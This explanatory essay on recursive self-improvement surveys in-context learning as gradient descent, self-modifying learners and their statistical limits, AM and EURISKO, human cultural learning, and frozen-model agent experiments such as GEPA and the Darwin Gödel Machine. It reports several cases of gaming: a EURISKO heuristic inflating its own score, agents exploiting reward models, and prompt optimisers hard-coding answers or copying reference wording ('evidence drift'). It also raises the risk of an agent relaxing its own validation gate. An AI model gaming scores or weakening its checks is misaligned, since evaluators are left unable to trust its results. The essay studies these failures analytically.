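A transformer can carry out these steps without changing its weights. Its state is the set of numbers it computes for each token, which every layer updates. Layers do this partly through attention, which compares each token with the others and adds to it a weighted sum of numbers computed from them. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form, can change every token exactly as one step of gradient descent would.

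In the shelf example, each job is a token holding the number of shelves and the hours still unexplained. To predict the time for three shelves, the layer multiplies 3 by the number of shelves in each past job, multiplies that by the job's unexplained hours, and adds up the results. It then scales the total by 0.1, which is the step size divided by the number of jobs:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3 hours

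That is the prediction for *w* = 1. The layer also subtracts the part it can predict from each past job, and the next layer works on the remainder.

| Layers so far | Unexplained hours, one shelf | Unexplained hours, two shelves | *w* | Prediction for three shelves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

No part of the network has to store *w* as a number. The shrinking remainders carry the same information.

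The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) partly answers this question by proving that a single layer of linear attention has the lowest possible error on noisy linear regression when its weights implement one step of gradient descent. Training will therefore find such weights if it reaches that minimum.

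Training can also tune the inner rule to its tasks. If the workshop's examples always covered one shelf and two shelves, a step size of 0.4 would take *w* from 0 to 2 in a single step. Training on many such examples could build that step size into the weights, which would make the inner rule faster than the general-purpose version of the same formula. Von Oswald and colleagues add that a layer could in principle also adjust to the particular examples it receives.

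These results establish that a frozen network can run a learning algorithm. They don't establish that large language models use gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt, because those models use a more complicated form of attention and learn from words.

### Nested Learning

If a frozen network can run gradient descent in its state, the difference between training a model and using it seems to be one of speed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google, develops this idea by describing a model as a set of learning processes, one inside another, each with its own data and rate of change. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's lasting knowledge, stop changing when training ends. In this view, training is in-context learning with the whole training set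 as the context.

Some recurrent networks make the inner learning explicit. They keep a memory matrix *M* in their state and correct it after each input with the delta rule. When the matrix is a single number, the rule is:

*M*(new) = *M* − η × (*Mk* − *v*) × *k*

Here *k* is the key the network looks up, and *v* is the value it should get back. With the shelf jobs and η = 0.2, *M* rises from 0 to 0.4 after the one-shelf job and to 1.68 after the two-shelf job. Each update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error for one example. Whether *M* counts as a weight or as working memory depends on the level of description, much as it did for the workshop program's lists.

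Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. They also argue that fixed weights limit how well a model learns within a single context. A transformer uses three matrices to turn each token into a key, a value and a query, and these matrices don't change after training. In the first layer, the word "bank" at a given position therefore gets the same key whether the text is about rivers or loans. Later layers can partly correct for this, but the researchers think a model shouldn't have to rely on them.

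Their own design, Hope, makes more of the inner rule adjustable. Small networks inside it produce the keys, the values, the step size η and the rate at which the memory fades, and Hope updates these networks as it reads. The networks also generate some of their own training targets. Hope therefore changes how it learns as it reads, unlike a transformer with a fixed inner rule. A second component, a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, keeps knowledge for longer, because a slow block may still hold something a fast one has overwritten.

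On three text-classification tests in which new categories kept arriving, models with Hope's additions were more accurate than the other methods compared, including ordinary in-context learning. This is some evidence that a more flexible inner rule helps. But Hope's designers still fixed the formula for each update, the squared-error target and the update schedule in advance, and ordinary training sets the starting values of every memory. The model can change the step size in its update formula but cannot replace the formula.

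### How the outer rule can limit the inner one

The shelf network's training limits what it can do. It has three layers, so it can take only three steps in one pass, and *w* gets no further than 1.75. A language model could take more steps by writing out intermediate results, since a fixed model with enough memory can run any algorithm, but it would have to select which algorithm to run.

The limit on what answers the network can give is harder to overcome. Suppose the workshop also cuts square panels, and the time depends on the area. A panel with sides of one metre takes one hour, and one with sides of two metres takes four. A network that learned only to fit straight lines through zero would approach *w* = 1.8 and predict 5.4 hours for a three-metre panel, when the right answer is nine. More examples would change the line's slope but never make it a curve. The lever network has the same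 weakness, because its first pull would be wasted in a game where the eleventh lever's payments carried no information.

The length of training tasks also affects what the network learns. Suppose the network trains on sequences that each cover a week of orders. Keeping careful records might slow the work this week and help only next year. Gradient descent would then remove the habit, because it lowers performance within the week.

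These limits come from the size of the network and the tasks people gave it, and people could ease them without changing gradient descent. A network trained on curves as well as lines could learn to distinguish them. Gradient descent's own limit is that it moves in small steps in whichever direction reduces the error. If every route from the present inner rule to a much better one passes through worse ones, gradient descent may never reach it. Nobody knows how often that happens when a network is learning how to learn, so it is hard to say how much the outer rule limits what can be learned.

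*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) gives a reason to think a fixed learning rule might not limit learning much in the long run. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, observes that fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithms have solved problems that once seemed out of reach, given enough experience and computing power. He argues that an agent in a closed system, with no new information from outside, could go far beyond its initial knowledge if it had good feedback, kept producing varied enough data, and had enough resources.

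His example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs. A proof checker rewards it for each new theorem it proves, and it can add its own lemmas to a growing collection. Over time it might learn to state more useful lemmas and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, without any change to its learning algorithm.

Mathematics is an unusually easy case because a proof checker doesn't make mistakes. For language in general, Schaul thought no existing training method provided good enough feedback. Predicting the next word can't take a model far beyond its training data, and an agent can learn to exploit a model that imitates human judgments. If he is right, many systems would stall for lack of reliable feedback long before their learning rule became the main obstacle.

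### The ceiling argument

Schaul nevertheless thinks that a system able to modify itself has the higher potential. He divides an agent into fixed elements, such as its substrate and any code it can't modify; transient elements, which disappear between tasks; and learned elements, such as weights and knowledge. The fixed elements put a ceiling on the agent's performance. If designers unfreeze one of them, the ceiling can rise but not fall, because the agent could always set the newly adjustable part back to its old value. If θ stands for what the agent could already change and φ for the part that used to be fixed at φ₀, then:

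best performance over all θ and φ ≥ best performance over all θ with φ = φ₀

Hope fits this pattern. Behrouz and colleagues show how to initialize its memory blocks from the feed-forward layers of an existing transformer. When the step size is close to zero, the blocks barely change and the model behaves much like the original, while a larger step size lets them adapt.

The argument doesn't depend on how low-level the unfrozen part is, so it applies to machine code as well as to a learning rule. But it covers only the best possible result, and Schaul cautions that learning dynamics could keep a system from reaching it. Suppose the shelf network could set its own step size. At 0.4 it would reach the right answer in one step. At 0.9 each step would overshoot by more than the last, and *w* would go from 0 to 4.5, then to −1.1, then to 5.9. The best possible result has improved, but the network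 might do much worse than it did with a fixed step size of 0.2.

The inequality also doesn't show how much the ceiling rises. For a system far below its present ceiling, raising it may make no practical difference. Schaul notes that some part always stays frozen, if only because of the laws of physics.

### When self-modification destroys the ability to learn

Unfreezing can do more lasting damage than a badly chosen step size. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that can change its learning algorithm, the family of rules it chooses from, its architecture, its substrate, or the way it selects changes. The agent makes a change whenever it can prove the change immediately raises its utility. They ask when such an agent keeps the ability to learn from examples.

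The standard is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A family of rules is PAC learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in the family. The number of examples needed must not depend on where the examples come from.

Whether a family can meet this standard depends on its capacity, which researchers measure by its VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the family contains a rule to fit every possible set of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the workshop program predicts that a job will be late if it takes at least *k* hours, and can choose any *k*. It can fit either answer for one job. But given a two-hour job and a four-hour job, it can't predict that only the two-hour job will be late, so the VC dimension of this family is 1. If the program could instead keep a list of exceptions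 of any length, it could fit any answers for any number of jobs, and its VC dimension would be infinite. Fitting all the past jobs would then be no evidence that it could predict the next one.

Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps its guarantee of learning if, and only if, there is a finite limit *K* on its capacity:

VC dimension of everything the agent could come to use ≤ *K* < ∞

The original version of the paper, from October 2025, applied the limit to each family of rules separately, but a later version applies it to all the reachable families together, which is a stronger condition. This matters because a family containing a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, yet an agent that can move freely among infinitely many such families may be able to fit anything.

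Wang and colleagues show how an agent could lose its ability to learn. They assume that it can always find a change that raises its capacity by at least one without worsening its fit to its present data, and that its utility includes a small bonus for capacity. Every such change then counts as an improvement, so the agent keeps making them and its capacity grows without bound. This case is rather artificial, since few designers would reward capacity for its own sake. But the limit on capacity applies whatever the agent values, and an agent that cared only about fitting its data could also cross it.

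Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if the new family stays under a fixed cap and the error on separate validation data falls by a set margin:

fall in measured error ≥ 2ε + τ

Here ε is the largest likely mistake in measuring a rule's error, and τ is the real improvement required. The threshold includes ε twice because both the old and the new rule could be mismeasured. If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. With high probability, every change that passes is then a real improvement.

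The rule also limits how many changes the agent can make. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30 and the best rule under the cap has an error of 0.10, it can make at most (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 0.01, or 20, changes. An agent that could edit the gate might relax it, so Wang and colleagues say the gate must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the same cap. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem of protecting it.

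In the paper's experiments, an agent with no cap finished with a test loss (its average error on new data) of 0.409, compared with 0.350 with the cap. The improvement is noticeable, but the uncapped agent did not collapse, and most of the support for the paper's argument comes from its proofs.

The proofs concern the worst case. Modern neural networks have enormous capacity and still learn well, because the patterns in real data are much more regular than in the worst case. Wang and colleagues accept this and say only that a self-modifying system has no general guarantee that it will keep learning well. The proofs also assume that examples arrive independently from an unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent that chooses what to try next.

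This is consistent with Schaul. A larger family of rules may contain a better rule, which is the ceiling argument, but the larger family also makes that rule harder to identify from limited data. A cap is a kind of inductive bias, so it can also exclude the right rule, as the restriction to straight lines did for the panels.

Two of the paper's other results apply more directly to rewriting low-level code. With a fixed family of finite capacity, any learning algorithm that finds the best-fitting rule has essentially the same worst-case guarantee, and no algorithm can provide one if the capacity is infinite. Moving to a different but equally universal substrate changes the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. By this measure, faster machine code would let a system learn sooner but not from much less data. In practice, a better learning rule often needs less data because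 it can favour patterns that are common in the real world, which a worst-case theory ignores.

A substrate with too little memory does limit what can be learned. A learner with only 1,000 possible internal states can't distinguish 1,001 values of *k* in the rule for late jobs, even though that family of rules has a VC dimension of just 1. A frozen network with a fixed-size state and no outside storage has the same kind of limit, though usually a much higher one.

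### AM and EURISKO

Decades before these results, Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO tested whether letting a program change its own learning method was enough. AM, from the 1970s, began with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. It rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, and it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After that, it made few new discoveries. Lenat thought that heuristics suited to sets became less useful as AM moved on to numbers, and AM could not write new ones.

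EURISKO could test, alter and replace its own heuristics because it treated them as concepts like any others. It helped Lenat win a national space-battle game tournament in 1981. One heuristic it produced raised its own score by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable ideas. EURISKO eventually stalled too.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained both programs' results in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983). AM stored its concepts as short LISP programs and found new ones largely by making small changes to them. This worked because LISP suits elementary mathematics so well that a small change to a program often produces another meaningful idea. For example, a test for whether two lists are equal might read:

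```
equal(A, B):  both lists are empty, or
              their first items are equal
              and equal(rest of A, rest of B)
```

Without the middle line, the program ignores what the items are and checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

Heuristics didn't fit LISP nearly as well. They were long pieces of code, and a small random change usually turned one into nonsense. Lenat gave EURISKO a new representation language that split each heuristic into many small named parts, such as when it applies and what it does. A change to one part was much more likely to produce another sensible heuristic. Lenat and Brown argued that the programs' success depended on this match between the language and the subject, and that much of the credit belonged to the person who had chosen the language.

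Hall thought the failures showed a limit on search. Suppose a program builds ideas out of 50 basic operations. There are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, possible sequences of six operations. If the program has already found two useful sequences of three and named each one, it can find their combination among 52², or 2,704, pairs. New concepts can therefore make a search far easier without changing the search method. But a program that has named 1,000 concepts, most of them useless, has a million pairs and a billion triples to search. Hall saw the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation and selection. He also noted that earlier systems that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area fixed in advance, while the general ones gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them.

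EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics and still stalled, which is good evidence that a system needs more than the ability to modify its improver to sustain self-improvement. It is weaker evidence that learned representations are enough. A better representation language helped a great deal, but Lenat had to supply it, and EURISKO never found one good enough to keep improving on its own.

The main handicap of self-modifying systems was that they had no reliable source of sensible changes. A language model trained on huge amounts of code can propose edits to a long program on any subject, and the edited program usually still runs and often does something useful. Schaul thought in 2024 that this ability might soon make self-modifying systems a pressing matter rather than a curiosity.

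## What people have achieved with an unchanged brain

Human history is the longest trial of improvement under a nearly fixed learning rule. Ten thousand years ago nobody could read, do long division or test a drug. Brains have changed little since then, so most of the difference comes from what people have learned and built.

People have learned better methods for solving problems. Someone who can only add needs 35 additions to find 47 × 36, but with modern numerals and a multiplication table, the same person needs only four small multiplications and a short sum. Better methods also speed up learning. Newton and Leibniz took years to work out calculus, but students now learn the basics in a few months.

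Both sides of the dispute accept this much, but they disagree about whether culture has improved how people think and learn or has mostly given the same minds more to work with.

### What learning to read changes

Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a part of the brain for reading it. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. The better people read, the more strongly a patch of the left visual cortex, the visual word form area, responded to strings of letters. Reading performance accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in this response between people. In good readers, written sentences also activated much of the brain's network for spoken language.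 Most of these changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults.

Readers and non-readers may differ in other ways, so it helps to study the same people as they learn to read. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school. Within months, a response to written words appeared in the usual place, mostly in tissue that had earlier responded weakly to pictures of tools.

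Reading also brings new mental abilities. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on Brain Functioning* (Pegado, 2022) reports that readers of an alphabet can manipulate single speech sounds, as in saying "cup" without the "c", whereas people who can't read can divide speech into syllables but can't do this. Readers also learn to override the visual system's old habit of treating mirror images as the same object. That habit helps with recognising a tiger from either side, but it makes "b" and "d" look alike, and children can go on confusing such letters for two or three years.

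Researchers used this finding to train first-graders to tell mirror-image letters apart, and had them nap afterwards to consolidate the memory. Pegado reports that the children's reading speed doubled. Here people used what they had learned about learning to make later learning faster, without changing anyone's neurons except through ordinary teaching.

The effects of literacy have limits. Dehaene and colleagues found that reading took over a little of the brain area used to recognize faces but left the strongest responses to faces intact. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* describes a large study of children that found no effect on general visual skills. *Why did humans surpass all other primates* reports no difference in the number of neurons in the hippocampal region between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight. Yudkowsky could accept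 all this evidence, since none of it shows a change in the way brains adapt.

### Culturally learned ways of thinking

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the broader claim, in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), that culture shapes "not only the grist but also the mills of the human mind". The grist is what people think about, and the mills are the mechanisms they think with. Heyes counts language, imitation and the ability to work out what others are thinking among the mechanisms that children acquire from the people around them.

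Heyes thinks even imitation is learned, though many psychologists thought babies were born with it. A boy who copies a man putting his hands behind his back has to match what he sees to a movement he can feel but not see. In her view, children learn these matches one by one, partly by watching themselves move and partly by interacting with other people. A large study of newborns tested eleven gestures and found no imitation of any. In another experiment, adults normally didn't imitate a robot's movements. After brief training that paired those movements with their own, they imitated the robot as much as they imitated people.

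The best evidence for recursion is that people also learn rules about whom to learn from, such as Heyes's example "copy the boat builder with the biggest fleet". These rules differ between cultures. Fijians, for instance, are less inclined than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. A boat builder who adopts a better rule will learn more from every later teacher, so the rule is part of what does the improving.

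Some critics call the theory premature, accuse Heyes of selecting favourable evidence, and think genes contribute more to imitation and to understanding other minds than she allows. In *Is cultural evolution always fast*, Brown challenges the idea that such mechanisms could evolve rapidly. Literacy is the safest example, since nobody thinks people genetically inherit a mechanism for reading.

Even on Heyes's account, evolution had to supply a starter kit, which includes a preference for faces and voices, faster learning of associations, and better control of attention. Other apes have a weaker form of much the same kit, and they don't become scientists when exposed to human culture. Modest differences in fixed features of the brain may therefore determine whether culture can accumulate at all. Yudkowsky argued something close to this from the comparison with chimpanzees.

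### A century of rising IQ scores

IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by an average of 0.28 points a year, or about 29 points over the whole period. If these gains are taken at face value, someone with an average score in 2013 would have outscored about 97 per cent of the people tested in 1909.

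Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41 points a year, while scores for crystallized intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge, rose by 0.21. If culture gave people only more facts, crystallized scores should have risen faster.

Psychologists disagree about whether people became more intelligent in general or only better at certain kinds of question. They infer a general ability, called *g*, from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If *g* had risen, the tests most closely tied to it should have shown the largest gains. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g*, checked this in 1,187 children from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. The size of the gain on each test did not closely match how strongly that test was tied to *g*. Comparing generations of children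 and comparing versions of the test also gave different answers about whether verbal or non-verbal scores rose more.

People may also be specialising. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found that Austrians' IQ scores rose in every area between 2005 and 2018. The link between different abilities weakened, but by so little that it could be chance.

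In some places the rise has reversed. In Norway, average scores fell among men born after 1975. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) compares brothers with the same parents and finds both the rise and the fall among them, which rules out genetic explanations. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline in fluid reasoning among German students.

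These results support the case for learned representations less strongly than they first appear to. The likely causes of the rise include better schooling, but also better nutrition around birth and better medical care, which improve the brain itself. The reversals also make it hard to see the Flynn effect as a process in which each gain leads to the next.

### Whether the cortex can learn anything

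Culture can reshape thinking only if the brain is flexible enough. Cannell, who described the universal learning machine, argued that the cortex (the brain's outer layer) is a general learner of that kind. The main evidence came from experiments published in 2000, in which researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could also use this area to see, though less sharply than normal.

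Cannell's other main example was echolocation. Some blind people click their tongues and judge the position of objects from the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues played recordings of such clicks to two blind men who were experts at this. Echoes in the recordings produced no extra activity in the men's auditory cortex, but they did in the visual cortex, which surely didn't evolve for sonar.

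A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often in other species too. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces, sometimes permanently, but otherwise well. The commenter asked why another region wouldn't take over if the cortex were a general learner. The rewired ferrets also saw less well than normal ones, as they would if the auditory cortex were poorly suited to vision.

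Cannell answered that layout could explain much of the consistency, because the visual cortex is where signals from the eyes arrive. Many stroke patients do recover lost abilities, though they have to relearn them. Reading gives Cannell a stronger argument. Dehaene and colleagues note that reading uses the same site in all cultures, and no one is born with a reading region, so a consistent location doesn't prove that a skill is innate. But the site is presumably consistent because it already had suitable connections and was already good at recognising shapes. The cortex seems to be a general learner with strong built-in preferences about where to learn what, and people can't change those preferences.

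### The burden of knowledge

Data on inventors give some support to the LessWrong wiki's prediction that discovery will one day need more than a lifetime of study. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer, specialising or working in larger teams, and Jones found all three responses in US patent records. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team was growing by about 17 per cent per decade. Inventors had also become less likely to switch fields.

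At that rate, it would take 500 years to add 30 years to the age of first invention, so the lifetime limit is still far off. But the lost time is already noticeable. In separate work, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years during the twentieth century. They started later and did not make up for it by staying productive longer.

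Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the output of research directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020. They treated progress as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41. At that pace, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

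Research productivity fell even though researchers in 2014 had better instruments, better training and far better computers than their predecessors. People had become better at research, but the difficulty of the problems had grown faster than their ability.

How bad this looks depends on the unit of measurement. Growth of 35 per cent a year adds 700 transistors to a chip that has 2,000, and 700 million to one that has 2 billion. Even if the second chip takes 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors. A commenter in the 2008 debate made the same point, but added that returns are poor if one counts how many moves ahead a chess program can look, because each extra move multiplies the work.

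The burden of knowledge that Jones described comes from the time each new person needs to learn what is already known, so a different kind of mind might escape it. But if ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, a machine would face the same difficulty even if it rewrote its own code.

### People and their tools as one system

Several of Yudkowsky's critics in 2008 rejected the premise that what humans think with had stayed the same. One argued that he should treat a person, their culture and their machines as a single system. People do much of their thinking with notebooks, institutions and computers, and a theory limited to neurons leaves out the part that is changing. Computers had helped to design better computers for decades, so the critic thought recursive self-improvement was already under way.

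Another commenter compared a society to a self-improving AI because it uses the ideas and resources it produces to remake itself. The main difference, the commenter said, was that each human generation takes about as long as the last, while each round of AI improvement might be shorter than the one before.

A critic also claimed that intelligence had been shaping brains for millions of years, because people choose mates partly for their minds. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had ever chosen a partner for a slightly mutated visual cortex that might make some later mutation useful. People chose among the brains that evolution had produced and did not design any.

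On culture and tools, he replied that inventing agriculture differed from rewriting one's own source code, and that people should admit this before arguing about whether the two had similar effects. Hanson thought the important question was which comparison was more useful for predicting the future. He argued that past innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, and that self-rewriting might be another.

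The critics seem right that the larger system improves itself. But if so, the human record is a worse example of progress through learned representations alone, because the larger system has changed its substrate many times, from clay tablets to paper to silicon, and now rewrites its software every day. If we exclude the tools, the record covers only what brains can do by themselves, which is much less than modern science.

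The brain also remains the slow part of the larger system. The critic who thought a self-improvement loop was already running expected it to go much faster once people were no longer part of it. Yudkowsky's view is similar, except that he expected a new process to begin rather than an old one to speed up.

### Which human limits a machine would share

A machine that learns but can't edit its code need not die as a person does. Someone can save what it has learned and load it onto new hardware, so later generations don't have to start from nothing. It can also take in knowledge much faster. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, while developers train language models on trillions. Jones's burden of knowledge would therefore be much smaller for a machine. In a network of fixed size, though, new learning can displace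 old learning.

People are slow to pass on ways of thinking, another limit that a machine could avoid. Heyes stresses that nobody can transfer a way of thinking whole to someone else. Children build their own version over years of contact with other people. If the workshop program learned a better way to test its rules, it could send the file to a thousand other workshops the same day. But identical copies would share mistakes and blind spots, so a thousand of them would be less useful than a scientific community of the same size, whose members start with different biases.

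The human limit that clearly also applies to a machine with locked code is the lack of access to its underlying machinery. The machine can't replace its learning rule, just as people can't replace the way their neurons adapt.

The machine would still have one advantage over people if it could run copies of itself. It could teach two copies in different ways, compare the results and continue with the better one. No person can do that with their own brain, and human teachers can only roughly approximate it by comparing different children.

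## Experiments in which the model stays frozen

Engineers can run that comparison on an AI agent by copying it, changing the copies and testing them all. Many recent experiments do this with agents whose language model is frozen, so only the scaffold changes. Some methods change only stored text, such as prompts, skills and memories, while others rewrite the program that calls the model.

### Changing only the text

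GEPA (2025) improves an agent's prompt. A language model reads a record of the agent's attempts at practice questions, suggests what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the versions that produce more right answers. ReasoningBank (2025) stores short written lessons from earlier attempts and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a similar task comes up. SkillOpt (2026) revises written instructions for particular skills.

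*VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Every method used the same frozen models and practice questions. With its original instructions, the smallest model answered 17.1 per cent of new questions about robot manipulation correctly. GEPA raised this to 29.0 per cent, ReasoningBank to 22.4 and SkillOpt to 20.5. But the ranking changed from model to model. On a larger model, GEPA scored only 4.8 per cent on the same questions and SkillOpt scored 37.6.

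Across four models and five kinds of image, SkillOpt averaged 59.2 per cent, GEPA 58.7 and ReasoningBank 53.8. Two systems that can rewrite the agent's program, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, averaged 54.1 and 56.0. A third recursive method, RRSI, scored slightly higher than all of these, at 59.6. The ability to rewrite the program gave no clear advantage here, perhaps because an agent that answers one question about one picture gains little from a better program.

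All these scores are for new questions of a familiar kind. Stored experience seems less dependable over longer stretches of work. Another piece titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on Philipp Schmid's blog, describes PAST-Bench, which tests whether an agent's memories help it in later episodes. In many of the scenarios, turning the memory on did not help.

### Better answers from worse evidence

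An agent can also get more answers right without getting better at the task. Jin and colleagues asked each agent to draw a box around the part of the image that mattered, and compared it with a box drawn by a person:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

Across three models, GEPA's new prompts raised accuracy by 7.3 points. When the researchers blurred the images, 3.8 points of that gain remained. For the smallest model, the gain was 7.2 points on clear images and 7.1 under the heaviest blur, so almost none of it came from better use of the images.

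One question was what an articulated bus was made of. With the original prompt, the model answered "metal" and drew a box that roughly fitted the bus. With GEPA's prompt, it also answered "metal" but drew the box around a bicycle. When the image was blurred, the model changed its answer to rubber or plastic with the original prompt but still answered "metal" with GEPA's. GEPA had written "metal" into its prompt as an example answer to questions about materials.

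Jin and colleagues define evidence drift as a lasting change that makes the answers more accurate but the boxes less accurate. Drift also affected Hyperagents, which in one case had given the model an instruction to copy the wording of the reference answers. The study doesn't measure how often drift happens, and the box a model draws may not show what it relied on. But drift is more serious for a self-improving agent than for an ordinary one, because a bad instruction stays in the scaffold and affects every later task.

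The researchers' remedy changes how the improver scores each candidate:

score = ½ × (answer + *w* × overlap)

The answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The overlap is with a reference box that the model draws once it has the right answer. The weight *w* is close to zero if blurring the whole image hardly affects the model's confidence in that answer, or if blurring the reference box alone accounts for little of the effect. A box therefore gets credit only when the image affects the model's confidence and the reference box seems to mark the part responsible.

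The better feedback, combined with grouping similar practice questions, raised GEPA's average accuracy from 58.7 to 67.0 per cent and that of Hyperagents from 56.0 to 68.3. With this feedback GEPA, whose improver never changes, scored 11 points higher than the ordinary version of Hyperagents, which can edit its own improver. On these tasks, the feedback was the main limit on the agents' performance.

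### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP, the 2024 program that improves its own source code, was an early example of the second kind of system. According to *Dalek* (2026), its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the frozen model but fell with weaker models. So a loop that rewrites its own code can make itself worse if the model doing the rewriting isn't good enough.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a larger system on the same principle, with tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a frozen model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another that can view a file or overwrite the whole of it. This agent is the first entry in an archive. The system then repeats four steps until it has produced 80 new agents:

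1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the parent's records of failed tasks and describes one improvement to its code.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

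The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few offspring. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no offspring gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose the weaker but less explored agent.

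On SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing particular lines and replacing a single passage. They had also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

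Three controls show where these gains came from. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so its descendants could get better at coding but never did the editing themselves. The second kept no archive and always worked from the latest agent that could still edit code. The third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as parent. The Polyglot figures are for the sample of tasks the researchers used during the runs.

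| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system gained 19 points on SWE-bench with an improver that never changed, compared with 30 when the improver could change. On Polyglot it gained 14 points, compared with 24. Most of the progress therefore didn't depend on the improver getting better. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more, and the archive is part of the outer program, which the agents can't edit. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

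The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench are probably due in part to better editors. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every edit. Drucker predicted in 2008 that self-modifying AIs would leave many more dead versions than live ones, which was about right for the control but too pessimistic for the full system. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a control run about $10,000. Some of the extra cost may be a result of success, since better agents tended to cost more to run and went on to longer tests.

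Progress in the control tapered off early, while the full system was still finding better agents after its 56th round. Self-improvement seems to have delayed the slowdown. The results contain no evidence that later rounds brought larger gains than earlier ones, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

They also assume that agents better at coding tasks are better at improving themselves, but an agent might score well on those tasks and still produce poor modified versions of itself. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well whole families of descendants perform.

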